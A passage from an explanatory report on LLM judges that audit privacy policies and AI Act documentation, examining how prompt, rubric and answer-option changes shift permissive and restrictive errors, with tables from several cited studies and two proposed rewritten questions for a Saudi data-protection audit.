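where gᵢ is the true share of valid feedback. This is the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, but a regression estimates all the unknowns together. Fourteen writers and 14 judges give 196 observed shares for 42 unknowns. The shares alone are not enough, because excellent feedback with accurate judges can produce much the same numbers as mediocre feedback with lenient ones. Without human labels the largest error was 15.8 points, about as bad as the worst single judge.

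With human labels for one writer's feedback, the regression matched the best veto, and with labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. That left only one labelled writer for each test, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. Labelling five writers' feedback also took about 200 hours. The regression assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every writer, which was far from true of Fiedler's judges on biology questions.

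## Changing the question, the rubric and the answer options

An auditor who finds that a model passes too many texts can rewrite the prompt, which takes less work than collecting hundreds of human labels. Some rewrites help the model distinguish complying texts from near misses (a higher d′), so both permissive and restrictive errors can fall. Others only raise the model's threshold for saying yes (c), which reduces permissive errors but increases restrictive ones. To tell which effect a rewrite had, the auditor needs both error rates from before and after the change.

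Verdicts change easily, so the direction of the changes matters as well as their number. According to Sadhu and colleagues, *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama and colleagues, 2025) found that models' legal interpretations are unstable when the prompt varies, but didn't diagnose why. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the amount of detail in their prompts for marking exam answers, 2.5% of verdicts changed on average. Varying how much the models reasoned changed 2.0%, but had no significant effect on accuracy or leniency. The main difference was that more detail made the judges stricter.

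### Asking for strictness

The simplest edit is to tell the model to be strict. Marino and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on their AI Act documentation. Their standard prompt asks for "rigorous but fair" scores, and the harsh version asks for "critical" and "harsh but fair" scores. They also tried leaving out the tone instruction and replacing the text of the law with the number of the relevant article.

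| Prompt for GPT-4o | Bias | Too high | Too low | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.458 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.558 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| No instruction about tone | +0.492 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.575 | 0.759 | 0.842 |
| Harsh | +0.125 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.791 |
| Article number only | +0.583 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.717 | 0.654 | 0.752 |

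The "too high" and "too low" columns are calculated from the published bias and mean absolute error. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

The harsh prompt removed almost three quarters of the bias, but all three other measures got worse. GPT-4o's overscoring fell by about an eighth of a point, and its underscoring rose by about a fifth of a point. Measuring only the bias would have made the prompt look successful. The rank correlation fell, so the prompt did more damage than subtracting the same amount from every score, which would have left their order unchanged.

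When the model gives scores, a less disruptive way to be strict is to keep the standard prompt and raise the pass mark, for example from 4 to 5. This also reduces false passes and increases false failures, but it keeps the standard prompt's better ordering of the texts. Marino and colleagues count scores of 4 and 5 as compliant and don't report results for a higher pass mark.

Sadhu and colleagues made two Llama models stricter without changing the wording of the prompt, by adjusting their internal activations towards "non-compliant" while they answered. This lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 79.2% to 73.3% on cases where its verdict had depended on the rule. Adjusting in the other direction didn't significantly help either model. The researchers treat the individual results as exploratory because they compared 16 settings, but the results give no reason to expect either adjustment to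 improve judgement.

Asking a model to be strict can still be useful if it has a measured permissive bias and a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no. But it is a poor default, because several of the newest models already grade more strictly than human raters on some tasks, and the instruction would presumably widen the gap.

### Adding detail to the rubric

More detailed instructions can change how lenient a judge is, even if they don't mention strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared three prompts for deciding whether an exam answer was correct. The shortest contained only a minimal instruction. The middle one added more detailed instructions and four examples, and the longest added principles for classifying answers, a reasoning procedure and more examples.

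The permissive share of errors fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and it fell for nine of the ten models. Accuracy barely changed. At the study's average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge would make about 21 errors on the 600 answers, roughly 17 permissive and four restrictive with the shortest prompt, and 11 permissive and ten restrictive with the longest.

The longer prompt therefore raised the judges' threshold for answering yes but left them about as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. The change was still worthwhile because it nearly removed the lean towards yes without reducing accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal detail where possible, since added detail rarely affects accuracy. However, their own figures support using the longer prompt for an audit in which wrong yeses go unnoticed.

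The result may not carry over to legal texts. The judges were given the correct answer, whereas someone checking a privacy policy has only a definition. The researchers also took most of their reference labels from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts, which hides any error that nearly all the judges shared. The longest prompt changed several things at once, so nobody can tell whether the principles, the procedure or the examples made the difference.

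Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier research in which long or complex prompts made judges less accurate, so a definition that resolves a known ambiguity is probably a better use of space than general advice to be careful.

### Naming the law and supplying its text

GPT-5's prompt in the Saudi study named no law, so the model could interpret "access" in its European legal sense. The last row of the GPT-4o table suggests that naming the PDPL would not be enough to fix this. The prompt for that row identified the article of the AI Act but did not include its text, so the model had to recall or guess what the article required. Supplying the text reduced the average overscoring from 0.65 to 0.51, slightly reduced the underscoring, and raised the rank correlation from 0.752 to 0.842.

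This is the best evidence among these tests that a change can improve discrimination. It comes from only one model, released in 2024, and a newer model may have memorised the Act better. The excerpts may also make the method look better than it is, because another model wrote them with the same articles in its prompt.

GPT-5's memory would be an especially weak basis for the Saudi audit. Alashwali and Alhuzali give the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, before the official regulation changed. A prompt that only named the PDPL would have relied on whatever version the model had learned in training.

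Pasting in Article 6 of the regulation unedited would bring back the phrase about a readable and clear format, so the auditor has to decide which parts of the legal text a policy must state and write that decision into the rubric. The auditor also has to change the general instruction, because telling the model to use only the policy text leaves it unclear whether the model may use a definition from outside that text.

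There is less evidence on how to word the rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested 20 areas of regulation and platform policy and found that verdicts responded more to altered rules in areas where the rules' sentences were more deeply nested. The number of exceptions and cross-references made no significant difference. Twenty areas are too few to be conclusive, but the result does not support the idea that simplifying legal syntax would by itself make a model attend to the rule.

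### Splitting bundled conditions

A question can ask about several things but allow only one answer. The Saudi question about copies asked about both the right to a copy and its format. The human readers noted a missing format in a separate comment, but GPT-5 had to cover both parts in one answer.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgement, from analytic ones, which score several dimensions, and atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes/no proposition. It cites evidence that checklists of separate items work better than one overall reward score. That evidence comes mainly from model training and doesn't show how splitting a rubric into items affects permissive and restrictive errors in an audit.

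The effect depends on how the auditor combines the answers. Suppose that a text must meet k conditions, that a model checks each with a true positive rate of a and a true negative rate of b, and that its errors on different conditions are independent. If the text has to pass every check,

- a text that meets all the conditions passes with probability aᵏ;
- a text that fails exactly one passes with probability aᵏ⁻¹(1 − b).

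With a at 95% and b at 80%, the results are as follows.

| Number of conditions | Complying texts wrongly failed | Texts with one fault wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% |

Going from one check to five more than quadruples the restrictive errors and hardly reduces the permissive ones. Splitting does better on texts with several faults: one that failed two of the five conditions would pass only about 3% of the time. It also helps if each narrow question is easier to answer than the broad one, as happened when a model checked clinical notes against a list of important facts. Otherwise, requiring a pass on every item is mostly another way of asking for strictness. (Errors on the same text are probably correlated in practice, which would make the increase in restrictive errors smaller.)

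The complaints requirement has five elements, including a response time. Only four of the 36 policies with a complaints mechanism gave one, so a rubric that demanded every element could pass at most four shops. Reporting the elements separately avoids having to choose between that rubric and one that passes all 36 for having a mechanism.

Splitting a question has a different benefit when its alternatives are joined by "or". The question about retention accepted either a period or the criteria for determining one. GPT-5 agreed with the corrected human answers 98% of the time, so splitting the question would hardly reduce errors, but it would show which alternative each policy met. All 42 policies that passed gave criteria, often phrases like "as long as necessary", and only eight also gave a specific period.

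### Defining the middle answer

In the Saudi study, the option "other" was easy to misapply for anyone who hadn't written the rubric. After the corrections for human error, GPT-5 and the readers disagreed on 62 answers. In 45 of these, either GPT-5 or the readers, but not both, had chosen "other".

During the analysis, the readers built up a codebook of definitions that specifies which partial declarations count as "other". Those definitions would have fitted into a few lines of the prompt. An explicit "not stated" option might also have helped, because GPT-5 was told to say clearly when it couldn't find the answer but wasn't told that this meant "no".

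Removing the middle answer would also reduce disagreement, partly because merging two answers removes any disagreement between them. Counting "other" as "yes" on both sides raises agreement from 83% to 90%, and counting it as "no" raises it to 88%, without any change in GPT-5's judgements. The audit would also no longer distinguish a shop that offers access from one that offers nothing. A model forced to choose between "yes" and "no" might have answered some of these questions differently.

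A middle answer can also mix how much of the requirement the text meets with how unsure the judge is. The AI Act experts rated "probability of compliance" on a five-point scale, where a low or middling score could mean that the documentation met part of the article or that the expert was unsure what the article required. Both happened in one published example, about a traffic system trained mostly on data from affluent districts. One expert gave it 3 because the developers had identified the bias without adequately fixing it. Another gave it 2 rather than 1, explaining that the article has few clear minimum requirements. A rubric can separate the two by using "partly stated" for what the text contains and a confidence score for the judge's doubt.

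Numerical scales cause similar confusion when nobody defines the midpoint. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales and converted the results to a range of 1 to 7. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models rated sentences 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of moderately toxic. Longer prompts that described the points on the scale reduced the problem.

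In that study, finer scales, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, produced smaller errors than the two seven-point scales. The researchers also cite a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues that found the best agreement with humans on a scale from 0 to 5. No scale is obviously best for legal judgements, where the categories matter more than the number of points between them.

### Listing what does not count

Exclusions address errors that a definition still allows. For a question about complaints, a rubric could state that general contact details, page footers and unsubscribe links don't count. For every question, it could also rule out headings with no text under them.

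The AI Act prompt already told the models to ignore any self-assessment in the documentation and to apply the cited article instead of general principles of AI governance. Five of the ten models were still more favourable than the experts. Marino and colleagues didn't test the prompt without these exclusions, so they may have reduced the bias without removing it.

An exclusion can easily be too broad. If a rule against counting general contact details applied to every question, it would rule out the only deletion method that ten of the Saudi policies gave. Each exclusion should therefore apply to a particular requirement, and it helps to state the exception beside it. For example, a general address doesn't count unless the policy tells users to send privacy complaints there.

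Some errors, such as GPT-5's two footer errors, need a change to the input instead of the rubric. Alashwali and Alhuzali made versions of the policies without headers and footers, but they describe using them only to count words. Giving GPT-5 these versions would have removed the footers without any risk of making it too strict elsewhere.

### Requiring a quotation

GPT-5 only had to name a heading, whereas the human readers also had to paste in the supporting paragraph, or write "n.a." if the policy had none. The readers would have had no paragraph to paste for the policy that consisted of headings.

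An auditor could require the same of a model in three steps:

1. The model copies the passage that supports a favourable answer, word for word.
2. A program checks that the passage occurs in the policy.
3. A second prompt shows the passage with the definition and asks whether it is sufficient.

The second step catches invented quotations but not real ones that fall short of the requirement. "You can access your personal data" appears in many policies, so the program would confirm it. Only the third step can reject that sentence as evidence of a right to a copy, and only if the definition distinguishes access from receiving a copy.

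Checking sufficiency can cause errors in both directions. A sentence that promises a copy may appear under a heading that limits it to European customers, and a judge who saw only the sentence would wrongly pass it. A policy may describe complaints in one section and refer users to an address in another, so either passage alone would wrongly fail. Including headings and allowing several passages reduces both problems, but also makes it easier to join statements that don't belong together.

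The requirement also moves the threshold slightly, or at least it might, since "not stated" becomes the only answer that needs no evidence.

In the quote-first experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, the prompt told models to copy the most relevant clause of the rule, rather than a passage from the case, before giving a verdict. They were mainly interested in cases where Llama 3.3 70B had given the same verdict however they altered the rule. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on those cases and on cases where its verdict had changed under at least two alterations.

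| Model | Verdict never changed (targeted cases) | Verdict often changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.8 | −0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | −0.1 | 0.0 |

No model improved significantly when the rule was quoted, and only Qwen2.5-7B got significantly worse, losing 2.8 points. The new prompt also supplied the full rule instead of its first 300 characters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quoting from the effect of the extra text.

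Both Llama models were already right about 92% of the time on the targeted cases, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also chose these cases based on one model's behaviour and used them for all five. The experiment gives reason not to assume that quoting makes a model read carefully, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model had to quote the policy and a program checked the quotation.

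### Adding near misses as examples

Definitions can remain abstract without a borderline case to illustrate them. Worked examples helped the stronger models judge the edited charts, but the Saudi prompt had none.

The choice of examples probably matters more than their number. For their rating tasks, Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose sentences that human raters had agreed on and that lay close to defined points on the scale, which makes the scale clear. A compliance judge needs borderline examples instead, because it can already classify silence as a fail and an explicit promise as a pass.

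A series of rejected near misses could teach the model to reject everything that resembles them, as happened to BERT with passive sentences. Pairs are safer (both of these are invented):

| Passage | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You can view your personal data in your account. | Partly stated | The policy offers access but no copy. |
| You can view your personal data in your account and ask us to send it to you. | Stated | Sending the data gives the user a copy. |

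The passages share most of their words, so the model can't use "view" or "account" as a cue for the answer. The labels also need to be checked for consistency, because a rubric's own examples can easily contradict each other, as they did in the accounting prompts that gave opposite answers for the same disclosure.

### Rewriting two of the Saudi questions

The questions about copies and complaints account for 55 of the 62 disagreements that remained after the human corrections. The two rewrites below apply the changes to those errors. They are invented, and nobody has tested them. The first concerns copies:

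> Judge the policy under Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Use the definitions below and no other legal knowledge. Under this law, seeing one's data (access) and receiving a copy of it are separate rights.
>
> Does the policy tell users in Saudi Arabia that they can ask for a copy of their personal data?
>
> - **Stated:** it offers them a copy, in any wording and any format.
> - **Partly stated:** it offers only access or "portability", or a copy of only some of the data.
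> - **Not stated:** it offers none of these, or has only a heading on the subject.
>
> For "stated" or "partly stated", quote the passage and its heading.

If the answer is "stated", a second question asks whether the policy promises a readable and clear format. The question about complaints begins with the same reference to Saudi law and ends with the same request for a quotation:

> Does the policy tell users in Saudi Arabia how to complain about the way the shop handles their personal data?
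>
> - **Stated:** it gives a channel, such as an email address, and connects it to complaints, concerns or disagreements about privacy. The policy doesn't have to use the word "complaint".
> - **Partly stated:** it grants a right to object to the use of personal data but gives no such channel.
> - **Not stated:** anything else, including general contact details and ways to unsubscribe from marketing.

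The next table matches the edits to the recorded disagreements, counting the two footer errors as permissive.

| Question | Edit | Permissive errors addressed | Restrictive errors addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Ask about the format separately | 0 | 18 |
| Copies | Define access or portability alone as "partly stated" | 6 | 13 |
| Copies | Exclude headings without text | 1 | 0 |
| Complaints | Accept softer wording that leads to a channel | 0 | 7 |
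| Complaints | Define a right to object alone as "partly stated" | 4 | 0 |
| Complaints | Require a connection between the channel and privacy complaints | 4 | 0 |
| Complaints | Exclude marketing opt-outs | 2 | 0 |

The edited rubric specifies an answer for each of the 55 disagreements, 17 permissive and 38 restrictive, but GPT-5 might not follow it.

Defining access is the edit most likely to improve discrimination, because it addresses errors in both directions on the same kind of policy. Accepting softer wording about complaints mainly lowers the threshold for a "yes". The readers found no complaints mechanism in 55 policies, and GPT-5 agreed on 49 of them. Some of those 49 may include a general invitation to send "questions or concerns", and the new wording could turn a correct "no" into a permissive error. The required connection to privacy is meant to prevent this, but a phrase such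 as "if you have any concerns" doesn't always make clear what the concerns are about.

Writing the definitions also reveals choices that were implicit in the original questions. The definitions treat "portability" as partial, as the human readers did, though many people would say that taking one's data elsewhere requires a copy of it. The readers also counted the five policies that named a data protection authority as the first place to complain as having a mechanism, but under the official guideline the authority is the next step for users whom the shop has failed to satisfy. The rewritten question doesn't settle this, so an auditor would have to add a line about it before the first run.

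In their survey, Chen and colleagues call criteria drawn from past failures "error-inductive" rubrics. These rubrics fit the failures they came from, so a test on the same 91 policies would favour the rewritten question. A fair test needs new policies, labelled by readers who haven't seen the model's answers. The original and rewritten questions should each be run several times on every policy, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of the rewrite. Adding the edits one at a time would show which of them matter.

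Because both versions are used to judge the same policies, the comparison can focus on the verdicts that change. Sadhu and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which checks whether changes from wrong to right outnumber those from right to wrong by more than chance would produce. If a rewrite corrected 20 verdicts and made eight correct ones wrong, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 4%. The auditor should then count the changes separately for policies that meet the requirement and policies that don't. If all 20 corrections were of permissive errors and all eight new errors were restrictive, the rewrite might have done little more than make the model stricter.
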